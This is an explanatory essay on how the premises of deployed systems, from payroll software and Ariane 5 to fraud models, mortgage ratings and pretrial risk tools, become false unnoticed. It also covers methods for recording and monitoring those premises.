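# Obsolete premises in deployed systems: how to find, watch and reassess them

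## What a system's premises are and how they become false

A deployed system is one that people rely on for real work, such as a payroll program, a flood barrier, or a statistical model that flags payments made with stolen cards. Each does its job only while certain conditions outside it hold. The tax rates in force have to match those in the payroll tables, and the river has to stay within the range of levels that the barrier's designers planned for. A *premise* is a statement about the world that must be true for a system to do its job, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Engineers usually call this an "assumption", which is a little misleading because it suggests that somebody assumed it, when often nobody did.

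An *obsolete premise* is one that was true when engineers built the system but is no longer true where people use it. This can happen even if the code hasn't changed. For example, payroll software can start to miscalculate pay because parliament changed the tax rates.

### Bugs, wear and old age

An obsolete premise is easy to mistake for a coding error after the fact, since both end with a program doing the wrong thing. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. It describes software development as a loop in which a programmer or an AI agent revises a program until an evaluator, such as a test suite, accepts it. The evaluator checks the program against written requirements, under a description of the conditions in which it will run. If the program breaks its requirements under conditions that the description covers, and the tests miss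 it, that is an ordinary bug. The paper calls the shortfall in the tests an evaluation gap, which a sound formal proof can close. If the description is wrong about the world, the paper calls this a model gap ("model" here means the description of the environment, not an AI model). A proof cannot close a model gap, because it covers only the conditions in the description.

An obsolete premise is usually a model gap that opens after release. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a graphics processor program that passes its tests and runs correctly until a driver update reduces the memory available to it and it crashes. Reviewing the original code would not reveal a mistake, because the code was correct when it was written.

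Wear is easier to rule out, because software has no material that degrades. In *Software Aging* (1994), Parnas considers the objection that a program is a mathematical object, so if it is correct today it will be correct in a hundred years. He accepts this but thinks it irrelevant. He argues that programs age anyway, either because their owners fail to modify them as needs change or because people who never understood the original design modify them badly. He treats separately the slowdown that occurs when a program does not release memory it has finished with, which he calls "kidney failure". This is about as close as software comes to wear, but a clean-up cures it, and it can happen without any change in the outside world.

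It is harder to decide whether outdated technology counts as an obsolete premise. Parnas recalls a program he built in 1960 that would still do its job perfectly, if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but that nobody would now use. Whether one of its premises is obsolete depends on what the job was. If the job was to compute certain results, all the premises still hold and the program is merely old-fashioned. But a program meant to keep customers relies on a premise about what they will put up with, and in this case that premise has become false. Krentsel and colleagues would call this a requirement gap, the difference between the written requirements and what people want. Anyone looking for a system's premises therefore has to decide first what the system is for.

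### Lehman's argument that premises must fail

The computer scientist Meir Lehman, who began by studying how IBM developed its OS/360 operating system in the late 1960s, thought that premises becoming false was closer to a law of nature than to occasional bad luck. *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (Lehman and Ramil, 2001) sets out the reasoning.

People judge an S-type program only by whether it satisfies a formal specification, in the mathematical sense of "satisfies". A routine that sorts a list of numbers is S-type because the list is either in order or not, regardless of what happens in the outside world. An E-type program operates in the real world or addresses a problem there, and people judge it by whether they are content with the results. Payroll, air traffic control and banking software are all E-type. The boundary is not completely firm, because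 programmers build large E-type systems out of small pieces with exact specifications, and those pieces take on E-type characteristics once they are in operation. For example, the lists may grow too long for the sorting routine even though it still sorts correctly.

An E-type program is finite, but the part of the world in which it operates has unlimited properties. The people who write the program have to leave nearly everything out, and with each omission they assume that the omitted thing will not matter. Lehman and Ramil treat these omissions as no less real than what programmers put in, and so conclude that every E-type program contains "an infinite assumption set". The set may be adequate at release. But as users gain experience and want more, the number of users rises, new constraints appear and the surroundings change, "a growing number of assumptions may become invalid".

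Using a program is one of the things that changes its surroundings. Lehman and Ramil (2003), in *Software Evolution*, point out that installing and using a system alters both the activity it supports and the setting of that activity. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025), a paper on software requirements, cites Daniel Berry for the same idea, that an E-type program ends up changing its own requirements. For example, if a route planner sends drivers down a quiet road, the road stops being quiet once enough of them follow the advice.

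Lehman drew from this his principle of software uncertainty, which holds that the real-world outcome of running any E-type program is uncertain and that nobody can know exactly where the uncertainty lies. Neither years of faultless operation nor a formal proof can guarantee the outcome. In his view, regularly recording and reviewing assumptions reduces the danger but never removes it.

This argument implies that nobody can list all the premises of an E-type system or certify that none of them has failed. Krentsel and colleagues come to much the same conclusion, 25 years later, about software that AI agents write. But the argument doesn't establish how many premises are dangerous. Nearly all members of the infinite set concern things that will never matter, such as the colour of the payroll clerk's shoes, and the set could hold five dangerous premises or five thousand. How often premises fail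 is an empirical question, and there is much less evidence about that.

Between 1974 and 1996, Lehman used his evidence to formulate eight "laws of software evolution". Most concern the growth and complexity of programs and the regularities of the organisations that maintain them, but two bear directly on premises. According to the law of continuing change, an E-type system becomes less and less satisfactory in use unless people continually adapt it. According to the law of declining quality, its quality will appear to decline unless its owners rigorously adapt it to changes in its operating environment.

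From the beginning, critics complained that Lehman had not defined his terms precisely and had based the laws on one atypical product of one atypical company. M. J. Lawrence ran statistical tests in 1982 and reported that some of the laws lacked significant support. Others objected to calling patterns in people's choices "laws". Lehman and Ramil answered that the human element justified the word, because the laws describe pressures from organisations and markets that no individual developer can alter, much as no individual trader can alter supply and demand. They replied to Lawrence that he had not dealt with how such tests should apply to very small data sets. But data sets too small to refute a law are usually not enough to establish it either.

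Lehman's FEAST project (Feedback, Evolution And Software Technology) provided a better answer to the charge about OS/360. From 1996 it collected release data on other systems, including an operating-system kernel, a banking transaction system and a defence system. Six of Lehman's eight laws of software evolution were broadly consistent with those data, one was still under investigation, and the data neither supported nor refuted the law of declining quality.

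By 2003 Lehman and Ramil held that the laws of software evolution no longer needed to be shown valid and that only where they apply remained to be shown, though they admitted that scarce data limited any statistical analysis. In their literature review, *The evolution of the laws of software evolution*, Herraiz and colleagues (2013) note that the laws have not been revised since 1996, although most of the studies questioning or confirming them came later. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) reports open-source data that mostly disagree with the law that programs grow smoothly and regulate themselves, and adds that Lehman worked mainly on privately managed projects.

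Of Lehman's laws, the law of declining quality most closely ties neglected software to falsified assumptions, but Lehman's own project produced no evidence for it. *The role and impact of assumptions in software development, maintenance and evolution* (Lehman, 2005) describes the gradual invalidation of assumptions as an inevitable and "probably dominant" driver of software change. The conceptual argument makes "inevitable" plausible for any system that stays in use long enough, but whether this driver is dominant depends on how often it causes changes, which counts of modules and changes per release cannot show.

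### Three routes to a false premise

Lehman and Ramil illustrate the uncertainty principle with a handful of assumptions, and these turn out to go wrong in quite different ways.

Programmers who stored years as two digits relied on a premise that was true for decades, until the century changed. Most people think of this kind of change in the world when they talk of a system going out of date. But a premise can also be false from the start. Engineers who set up control software for a particle accelerator without allowing for the moon's pull had such a premise, if the machine needed that degree of precision. Some premises depend on where the system is used. When designers deliberately limit a program to one geographical region, their premise can stay true there indefinitely and become false only for people who install the program elsewhere.

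Only a premise that once held can become obsolete, so the accelerator engineers' premise does not qualify. Different kinds of false premise need different checks. If a premise was already false at launch, a realistic test before release might reveal it, but comparing today's conditions with those at launch never will, since nothing has changed. If a premise becomes false later because the world changes, the system will rightly pass the test before release, and only continued observation can reveal the problem. When people move a system to a new use, the time to check its premises is during the move, although checking seems least necessary then because the system has a good record.

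### Ariane 501

The first flight of the European launcher Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, shows how this happens. The launcher broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. Le Lann's *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) put the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs (0.37 billion dollars) and a year's delay to the programme. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the source for the account that follows, traced the accident to a single variable.

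On Ariane 5, the inertial reference system measured the launcher's orientation and motion. This unit had gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer, and it sent its results to the main on-board computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The launcher carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design was practically the same as the one then used on Ariane 4.

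Before launch, the unit has to find the directions of gravity and north. The software that does this, the alignment function, gives meaningful results only while the launcher stands still in a known position. On earlier Ariane models, the engineers nonetheless let it run for 50 seconds after the unit had switched to flight mode, in case the countdown stopped in its last few seconds. The ground crew could then restart the countdown without a fresh alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more, and still use a short launch window. This was useful once, in 1989.

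Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The Board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on the earlier rocket. As a result, the alignment function ran until about 40 seconds into Ariane 5's flight.

The software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the launcher's horizontal velocity. It converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number, which can be very large, to a 16-bit signed integer, which causes an error if the value exceeds 32,767. Programmers can protect a conversion against this error, but the protection takes processor time, and the project had limited the computer's workload to 80%. So the team analysed every operation that might cause an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four of them but left the other three,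 including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they judged that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

The conclusion was true on Ariane 4, where the horizontal bias cannot reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start and builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, and the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The justification for leaving the variables unprotected was not in the source code, so an outside reviewer had little chance of finding it.

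About 37 seconds after the start of main-engine ignition, the horizontal bias in the standby unit exceeded the limit, and the unit's computer shut down. About a twentieth of a second later, the active unit shut down for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It processed a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The launcher turned more than 20 degrees off its line of flight, the boosters began to separate from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired.

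The specification required the shutdown after any error of this kind. Engineers in the Ariane programme thought of failures as random hardware faults. Shutting down a unit after such a fault makes sense, because an identical backup can take over. This doesn't work for a software fault, because the backup runs the same software and receives the same inputs. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board remarks that the required response switched off two units that were both still healthy.

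Tests could have caught the problem at two levels. The supplier tested the unit itself rigorously against environmental conditions, but nobody ran it through the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. The tests left out the trajectory because it was not in the specification. A test with simulated accelerometer signals was feasible and would have exposed the failure. At the next level, a simulation facility ran many complete flights, including the nominal trajectory, but with software stand-ins for the two real units. The project had originally planned to connect the real units but dropped that plan in 1992, partly because the test electronics could not match the unit's precision and partly because the unit was already considered fully qualified. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still saw a definite risk in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation. After the accident,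 investigators faithfully reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the actual trajectory data.

Of the three routes, the premise about the horizontal bias seems to fit the move to a new use, since it remained true on Ariane 4 but failed on Ariane 5. This classification depends on what one counts as the system. If the system is the Ariane 5 launcher rather than the inertial reference unit, the premise was false from the start, because no version of Ariane 5 ever satisfied it. For most purposes the unit is the better choice, because its record on Ariane 4 made people confident. The shutdown rested on a different premise, that an error means a random hardware fault. This was no truer on Ariane 4, where the backup also had the same software as the unit it backed up, but it didn't matter until another premise failed.

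The Board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the software, and *Ariane 501* (1996), a public statement by the space agency ESA, repeated that conclusion. Le Lann rejected it, arguing that the software engineers were not to blame and that the faults lay in how the project had captured the requirements and the assumptions about the environment, and in how it had sized the on-board computing system. He seems to be right about the horizontal bias, since the supplier followed its specification, which did not cover the rocket's flight path. But his diagnosis tends to hide the Board's point that the launcher could have survived the false premise with a protected conversion, or with a unit that went on sending its best estimate after an error. ESA's corrective measures addressed both diagnoses. The project would switch off the alignment function after lift-off and stop shutting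 down the processor on a fault, and it would also run real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

### Premises that come from data

On Ariane, a group of engineers discussed the horizontal bias and argued that it was safe. A machine-learning model can depend on a premise that nobody may ever have discussed. Such a model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable values. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these values until the function's outputs on a set of examples, the training data, come close to the right answers. The model is deployed when an organisation starts using it on new cases, whose answers nobody knows yet. Suppose a bank trained a model in 2024 on its card payments, each labelled genuine or fraudulent, and that thieves that year usually tested a stolen card with a small purchase before making a large one. Training would give weight to this pattern,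 and the model would then work well only as long as thieves kept the habit. Nobody proposed this premise and no line of code states it, so a reviewer looking for its justification would find only the model's long list of numerical values.

Training data also reflect the place they came from. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025), which deals with medical systems that keep learning after deployment, lists some local influences: how a hospital collects its data, its procedures, the behaviour of the staff who use the system, and the mix of patients. Because of these influences, copies of one system at different hospitals would eventually give different outputs for the same input.

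A trained model can acquire a false premise by any of the three routes. If the bank's staff had mislabelled a common type of fraud as genuine, the model would be wrong about it from the first day. If thieves changed their habits in 2025, the data would no longer match what the model had learned, which practitioners call drift. If the bank installed the model at a foreign subsidiary, the model would rely on patterns learned from domestic thieves, which may never have held in that country. Letting the model learn continuously from new payments might help with drift, but each update would add premises that, like the original ones, nobody had stated.

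## Why a failed premise goes unnoticed

Suppose that in 2025 thieves stop testing stolen cards with small purchases. The bank's 2024 model starts to pass more of their payments as genuine, but it still responds within milliseconds and doesn't crash, and the number of alerts stays within the usual range, so nobody at the bank has a reason to investigate. This is a *silent failure*, a failure in which every signal the operator watches looks normal.

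Premises often fail silently because the people who decided which signals to watch usually relied on the same premises when deciding. Some failures are still noticed quickly. If payroll software uses last year's tax rates, for example, employees who check their payslips soon complain.

### A test for silence

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives a precise definition of an undetected failure. M is the list of measurements that the operator has deployed, M₁ to Mₙ, and each has a normal range based on how it behaves while the system works properly. For a system in state s, the detectability δ(s, M) is 1 if at least one measurement is outside its normal range and 0 otherwise. A failure is undetected when δ(s, M) = 0, and it stays undetected until the operator adds a measurement, somebody reviews the outputs by hand, or the harm shows up somewhere else.

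By this definition, whether a failure is silent depends as much on what the operator monitors as on the failure itself. The thieves' change of habit is silent if the bank counts only alerts and crashes, but not if it also tracks how many confirmed frauds began with a small purchase. The test also depends on knowing that the system is failing. δ cannot establish this, so somebody has to decide it by comparing what the system does with its purpose.

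Bajaj calls blindness *incidental* if an available signal would have shown the failure but nobody was measuring that signal. For example, in 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. The citations looked right, so he noticed nothing wrong when he reviewed them, but a search of a legal database would have exposed them. Blindness is *structural* if no function of the available signals can distinguish a failing system from a working one. The operator then needs a different kind of measurement, because another alarm on the same data won't help.

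Missing monitors are common because people rarely monitor a premise they don't know they hold. Surfing Complexity's *The problem with invariants is that they change over time* discusses code at the company Oxide that worked only if any memory lent to it fit into a single region. A colleague then changed how the system packed tasks into memory, which made the premise false. The team did not notice, even though the code was still simple and easy to read. According to the blog, such a change can happen arbitrarily far from the code that depends on the premise. One reader replied that programmers should write tests for such conditions, but they can only test for conditions they know about.

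The distinction between incidental and structural blindness depends on which signals one counts as available. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is an error in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. The error corrupted part of the training calculation while every measure taken during training looked healthy, and a contributor found it only by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj counts this as structural because no measurement made during training could have revealed the error. But anyone could have compared the code with the specification at any time, so the failure is structural only if that comparison doesn't count as an available signal.

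### How often failures are silent

Bajaj collected 50 incidents involving AI systems to estimate how common silent failures are. The main count excludes 14 that were composites based on anonymised company failures. The other 36 came from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and company postmortems. Of these, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning no alert fired and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

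The share of failures that were silent varied widely by type. None of the four infrastructure failures, such as outages, was silent, but eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures were. All five "evaluation" failures were silent by definition, since the category consists of faults in the measuring equipment. Without them, the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%.

There are other reasons to treat the figure as rough. Bajaj, an independent researcher, decided alone which incidents were silent. A second annotator agreed with Bajaj on all 20 incidents in a subsample, but classified only the type of failure, not whether it was silent. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 68%.

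The sample is far from random, and it is hard to say whether the selection makes the result too high or too low. Public records can't include failures that nobody has discovered, which lowers the result. But a fault that sets off an alarm and that engineers fix within an hour rarely ends up in court, which raises it.

Bajaj's notion of an AI failure also covers failures of ordinary accounting software. Only four of the public incidents fall under "model drift", the category closest to an obsolete premise, and two of those were silent. So the count is some evidence that silence is common among AI failures that reach the public record, but almost none about how often obsolete premises in particular fail silently.

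### Five ways to lose the evidence

The accounting software was Horizon, which the British Post Office used in its branches from 1999. Its discrepancies led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters, the people who ran the branches. The Post Office audited the accounts, but according to Bajaj, the audits treated Horizon's output as the truth. If auditors compare the cash in a branch with Horizon's figures on that basis, they will attribute Horizon's errors to the branch. This premise was false rather than obsolete, but in either case a check that shares the system's premise can't reveal that the premise is wrong. Ariane's identical backup unit had the same weakness.

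A long record of success is evidence only about the conditions in which a system has run. A program that stored years as two digits could run without a fault every day from 1970 to 1999 and never be tested on a date in 2000. Programs that handled future dates, such as the last payment on a 30-year loan, exposed the problem earlier. A good record can also make further checks seem unnecessary, as it did on Ariane.

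Sometimes the evidence that a premise has failed arrives late. The bank learns that its model has missed a fraud when the cardholder reads a statement and complains, perhaps six weeks after the payment. *Label delay* is the time between a model's prediction and the point when people know whether it was correct. Until the cardholder complains, the bank's records show the payment as genuine, so the model's results for the most recent weeks always look better than they are. Some cardholders never complain, and those frauds remain in the records as correct predictions. Statistical tests on incoming payments can reveal some changes sooner, but they cannot identify which payments were fraudulent.

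Competent staff can also hide a failure by correcting its effects. For example, a payroll clerk might notice that the software applies an old overtime rule and correct the affected payslips by hand every month. The employees get the right pay, so nobody complains, and the software's error rate measured from complaints is zero. The failure becomes visible when the clerk retires, by which time the company may have forgotten that the rule changed. If the clerk had logged each correction, the company could have seen the failure in the first month.

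The last mechanism is the hardest to get around, because the system's decisions remove the evidence that would show they were wrong. When the bank's model blocks a payment, the bank never finds out what would have happened if the payment had gone through. A genuine customer may pay with another card, and the blocked payment then looks like a prevented fraud in the bank's records. If the bank later retrains the model on these records, the model will learn its own mistakes as correct answers. The bank can recover some of the evidence by letting through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block, but it has to accept the losses from those that turn out to be fraudulent.

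### Mortgage ratings before the 2008 crisis

Several of these mechanisms worked together in the models that rated US mortgage securities. Banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities that gave investors the right to the repayments. They divided each bundle into layers called tranches. Losses fell on the lowest tranche first, so the top one lost money only if a great many borrowers stopped paying. Banks then pooled tranches of different mortgage securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which they divided into tranches again. Rating agencies, including Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), used statistical models to estimate the risk and gave the top tranches their safest grade, triple-A. The banks could not have sold the securities without these grades, according to a passage from the official inquiry reproduced by the finance blog Calculated Risk (2011).

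The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to establish the causes of the crisis, conducted that inquiry. According to its 2011 report, CDOs rested on the premise that successful loans in one region would offset losses in another. This would be true if house prices fell in one region at a time, but not if they fell nationwide.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much depended on this. Suppose that a CDO draws on loans from ten regions, that each region has a one-in-ten chance of a severe slump in any year, and that the top tranche loses money only if at least five regions slump in the same year. If the regions slump independently, the chance of a loss is

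P(X ≥ 5) = Σₖ₌₅¹⁰ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0016,

where X is the number of regions in a slump. This is about one year in 600. If all ten regions always slump together, the top tranche loses money one year in ten. The agencies' models did allow for some connection between regions, but too little.

Checking the forecast for each region separately would not expose the error, because each region has a one-in-ten chance of a slump whether the regions move together or independently. A run of good years would not expose it either. If the regions move together, nine years in ten pass without a slump anywhere, compared with about one in three if they are independent. The quiet years that reassured investors would therefore be more typical of the dangerous case, where the regions move together.

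The real data had the same defect. The agencies had little information on how high-risk mortgages performed, and hardly any from a period of flat or falling house prices. While prices rose, borrowers who could not pay could usually sell the house or refinance, so even bad loans seldom ended in default. The rising prices that the ratings depended on also made the default rate look normal.

When prices fell, borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country, wherever risky loans were concentrated. The Commission found that the greatest losses fell on banks that had arranged CDOs, such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and on firms that had guaranteed them, such as the insurer AIG.

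Many people reject the idea that the premise failed unnoticed. They say plenty of people doubted it and the rating agencies kept using it because it was profitable. There is good evidence for this. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, Moody's and S&P publicly warned about problems in the mortgage market as early as 2003 but kept issuing inflated ratings until July 2007.

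*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that by 2006 both agencies knew their ratings were inaccurate and had revised their models, but did not apply the revised models to securities they had already rated. This delayed thousands of downgrades. The agencies also had a motive, since banks paid them to rate the securities. A statement on the investigation from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reports that the three largest agencies' revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from complex products of this kind.

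But fees do not explain why the banks and insurers lost so much. The Commission says these firms believed their own models and kept the tranches they thought safest. A firm that was pretending to believe the premise would have sold them. The agencies say in their defence that the fall in prices was unprecedented and surprised most of the market.

The doubters also saw only part of the problem. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission thought the crisis was avoidable and said that people in finance and government had ignored warnings. But it also found that senior officials who knew there might be a housing bubble did not see that its collapse could threaten the whole financial system. They thought risk had been spread out when it had become concentrated. Fast-rising house prices did not reliably signal a crash either. The Commission cites a study in which prices had risen faster than in the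 United States in more than half of the developed countries examined. Some of those countries, including Canada, escaped a sharp fall, while Britain, Ireland and Spain did not.

On balance, the reply seems right about the agencies from 2006 onwards. Once a revised model was producing different results, the failure was no longer silent, and the agencies failed to act. The reply is only half right about the earlier period. Analysts' worries about house prices did not enter the ratings, and the figures that entered them looked fine. This blindness was incidental, because anyone with the model could have asked what would happen to a triple-A tranche if prices fell everywhere. The fees help explain why the agencies had so little interest in asking.

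### Pretrial risk tools after bail reform

When deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, many US courts consult a risk tool, which uses the records of earlier defendants to estimate how likely someone is to miss a court date or commit another offence. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), Koepke and Robinson argue that bail reform can make those records obsolete, so that tools trained on them produce "zombie predictions". If a court starts sending reminders by text message, for example, fewer people will miss their court dates, but a tool trained on older cases will keep predicting the old rate. Defendants will then look riskier than they are, and judges may detain people whom the reform would have helped return to court.

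Kentucky may be an example. The Intercept (2020) reported that the state's assessment rated people without a permanent address as high risk, on the presumption that they would fail to appear in court. Shameka Parrish-Wright, who managed the Bail Project's Kentucky site, said her homeless clients did return to court with the organisation's help. This is one manager's account of clients who had help, and she gave no figures. But it shows how a premise can stop being true for one group while the tool keeps giving them the same score.

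Courts can revalidate a tool by comparing its scores with outcomes in recent cases, but some comparisons miss a zombie prediction. Suppose that half of all defendants score high and half score low, and that before the reform 30% of the high scorers and 10% of the low scorers missed court. Reminders then halve both rates, to 15% and 5%. Analysts often measure how well a tool ranks people by the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court scored higher than a randomly chosen person who attended, counting ties as half. This measure barely moves, from 0.66 to 0.64, so the tool seems nearly as good as before. Comparing predicted rates with actual rates would show that the tool now predicts twice the actual risk.

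Neither comparison covers how judges read the scores. The researcher Megan Stevenson told The Intercept that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. If so, the tool also relies on a premise about how judges interpret its scores, and comparing scores with outcomes would not test that premise.

Detention also removes some of the outcomes, because a person in jail cannot miss a court date. If judges detain most of the high scorers, nobody learns how many of them would have returned to court. The high scorers whom judges do release are probably not typical, since a judge may have seen something reassuring that the score left out. If 15% of them miss court when the tool predicted 30%, the tool may be out of date, or the judges may have released the people who were less likely to miss court. Where courts assign cases more or less at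 random, comparing judges can help to separate these explanations, because those who release more high scorers than their colleagues supply some of the missing outcomes.

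## How to find and record the premises of a system

People can watch a premise only if they know the system depends on it. A *premise register* is a maintained list of a system's known premises. Each entry gives the evidence for the premise, the person responsible for it, a limit and a *signpost*. A signpost is an observable event or measurement that shows the premise is weakening or has failed.

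Suppose the bank wants a register for its fraud model, which scores every card payment. The bank blocks payments with very high scores, lets through those with low scores, and sends the rest to human reviewers, who may phone the customer. If no reviewer reaches a payment within two hours, the bank releases it.

### Searching for premises

The search starts with the system's purpose, because the purpose determines which statements count as premises. If the bank wants to keep its customers as well as lose less money to thieves, it relies on the premise that customers will tolerate an occasional blocked card. It wouldn't need that premise if it only wanted to lose less money, because it could then block every suspicious payment and ignore how customers react.

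The next step is to collect the documents and look for numbers in them: limits, constants, test conditions and the dates of the training data. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, treat numbers in a system's goals and requirements as clues to its premises. Their main example is TCAS, a cockpit system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. One requirement was for TCAS to protect two aircraft closing horizontally at up to 1,200 knots, because the designers assumed that commercial aircraft flew no faster than 600 knots. Another set the maximum traffic density at 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. The premise behind this figure had a time limit, since the designers thought traffic might reach that density by 1990 and would not exceed it for 20 years.

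Documents rarely explain how people use a system now, so whoever is looking for its premises also has to question its builders, operators and users. The builders may remember why they chose a particular number. A payroll clerk who corrects payslips by hand every month could quickly name a false premise.

The design itself can also reveal premises. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a report by the research institute RAND for the US Army, recommends going through a plan's statements about what the organisation will do and asking what each implies about the world. This works best for statements that express a choice. An army that stresses offensive operations over defensive ones is probably responding to something about the world, but a promise to produce the best soldiers reveals little, because no army would plan otherwise. For a deployed system, the equivalent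 is to ask what change would make each design choice wrong. The bank's two-hour rule, for example, would be wrong if reviewers often needed three hours.

The last step, searching for what the designers left out, is the hardest. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the local ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could remove them. Reading the device's specification more carefully would probably not have helped, because nobody had thought of ferries.

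Someone from outside the team may think of premises that the team has missed. In his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar suggests showing people the list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." A *load-bearing premise* is one whose failure would force a change in the system or its use. The caveat encourages a fresh reader to add something that seems too obvious to mention, and Dewar says some of the most critical hidden assumptions are found this way.

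### What three methods find and miss

Lehman and Ramil wrote their rules for people still building or changing a program. Developers should record each assumption when they make it, along with the reasons for the design. If a specification leaves something open, the developer who settles it should record the decision in an "exclusion document" or get approval to add it to the specification. The team should also estimate how likely each part of the program's surroundings is to change and store the assumptions by category. They should review each category at intervals based on how likely it is to change, or when an event calls for it. Where possible, different people should write the program and validate it.

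These rules capture a premise while someone still knows the reason for it. On Ariane, they would have required the team to record why it left the horizontal bias unprotected, in a place where a reviewer could find it. They are less useful to someone who inherits a ten-year-old system with no records. Developers also can record only the assumptions they notice. Lehman and Ramil leave open whether following their recommendations significantly affects how software evolves.

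Dewar's method suits an inherited system better because it works backwards from a finished plan. Dewar and colleagues applied it to a September 1990 draft of the US Army's future doctrine. They read the documents, interviewed the people who had written them, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. Fifteen were explicit in the documents and eight were implicit. Looking back at a sample of the list, the analysts judged that only the implicit assumptions were arguably important.

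One of these was that American long-range weapons would be effective. As evidence that the doctrine assumed this, the analysts pointed out that it relied on the weapons in several ways, would suffer if they did not work, and contained no discussion of what to do in that case. They also looked for assumptions that people know about but suppress, such as that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years, and suggested reviewing these in private if necessary. At the bank, a suppressed premise might be that management will not cut the review team.

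The main weakness of Dewar's method is that it relies on a plan, and the parts of a working system may not affect each other as the plan's writers intended. Leveson and Thomas's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) concentrates on these interactions. Analysts first decide which harms to prevent. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. They ask when each control action, or its absence, would be dangerous, and work out how that could happen. Designers add safeguards against these scenarios, and each safeguard rests on premises of its own.

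The reviewers are controllers in the bank's control structure, and one dangerous case is that the bank releases a fraudulent payment because nobody reviewed it within two hours. The safeguard therefore depends on the bank having enough reviewers, a premise that someone examining only the model would miss.

When two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, relied on pilots to follow its instructions even if an air traffic controller contradicted them. Leveson and Thomas list three premises about how people would handle such a conflict: two controllers would be on duty, pilots would follow TCAS, and airlines would train them to do so. The Swiss control centre had not met the first premise at night for some time. The airline had also long failed to give its pilots the required training, and apparently nobody was making sure that it did.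 Nobody had checked whether pilots were following TCAS. All three premises were about people, so inspecting the equipment would not have revealed that any of them was false.

STPA can miss premises unrelated to the harms the analysts listed. It also tends to miss what a model has learned from data, because the control structure shows the model as a single box.

### How complete a search can be

Most of the evidence on how completely these methods find premises comes from the people who developed them. Dewar reports that a typical application finds at least one or two hidden assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable, meaning that plausible events could make them false. In late 2000, for example, his team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume the economy would keep booming. This surprised the head of planning, and the market turned before the company had fully considered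 a downturn. But Dewar concedes that it is difficult to measure how many surprises the method has prevented, and the number of premises analysts found does not show how many they missed.

Leveson and Thomas make the stronger claim that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. Leveson developed STPA, so independent evidence matters. VTT, a Finnish research organisation, compared several methods for nuclear control systems in 2014 and reported that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional methods ignored. It also thought more independent experience with STPA was desirable.

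Other analysts have found gaps in STPA's results. According to *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a 2014 post on a system-safety mailing list, Daniel Jackson applied a different technique, Alloy, to an example from Leveson's book in 2010 and found some things that STPA had not. Jan Sanders then started an analysis with a third method and found more that Jackson seemed to have missed. Sanders worked in a group led by the post's writer, so the account is not neutral. Still, it is consistent with the idea that every search finds only some of the premises.

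Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, disputes the common view that completeness is impossible, and says that any decent method of hazard analysis has at least an informal test of relative completeness. Such a test is relative to the diagram the analysts have drawn. They can verify that they have asked every question about every control action in it, but if they left out a ferry, the test will not reveal the omission.

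Two teams that search separately can make a rough estimate of what both have missed. If one team finds n₁ premises, the other finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

For example, suppose the first team finds 20 premises and the second finds 15, with ten in common. The second team found half of the first team's premises, so it probably found about half of all premises, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five are missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The same premises are likely to be hard for both teams to find, which would make the estimate too low. Somebody also has to judge whether two differently worded entries describe the same premise.

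### Whether a partial register is worth keeping

Lehman and Ramil recommend keeping even an incomplete record of a system's premises, to make surprises rarer. If every real-world program has infinitely many premises, as Lehman argued, no register can list them all. A register may therefore give false comfort, because the premise that fails could be one that nobody wrote down.

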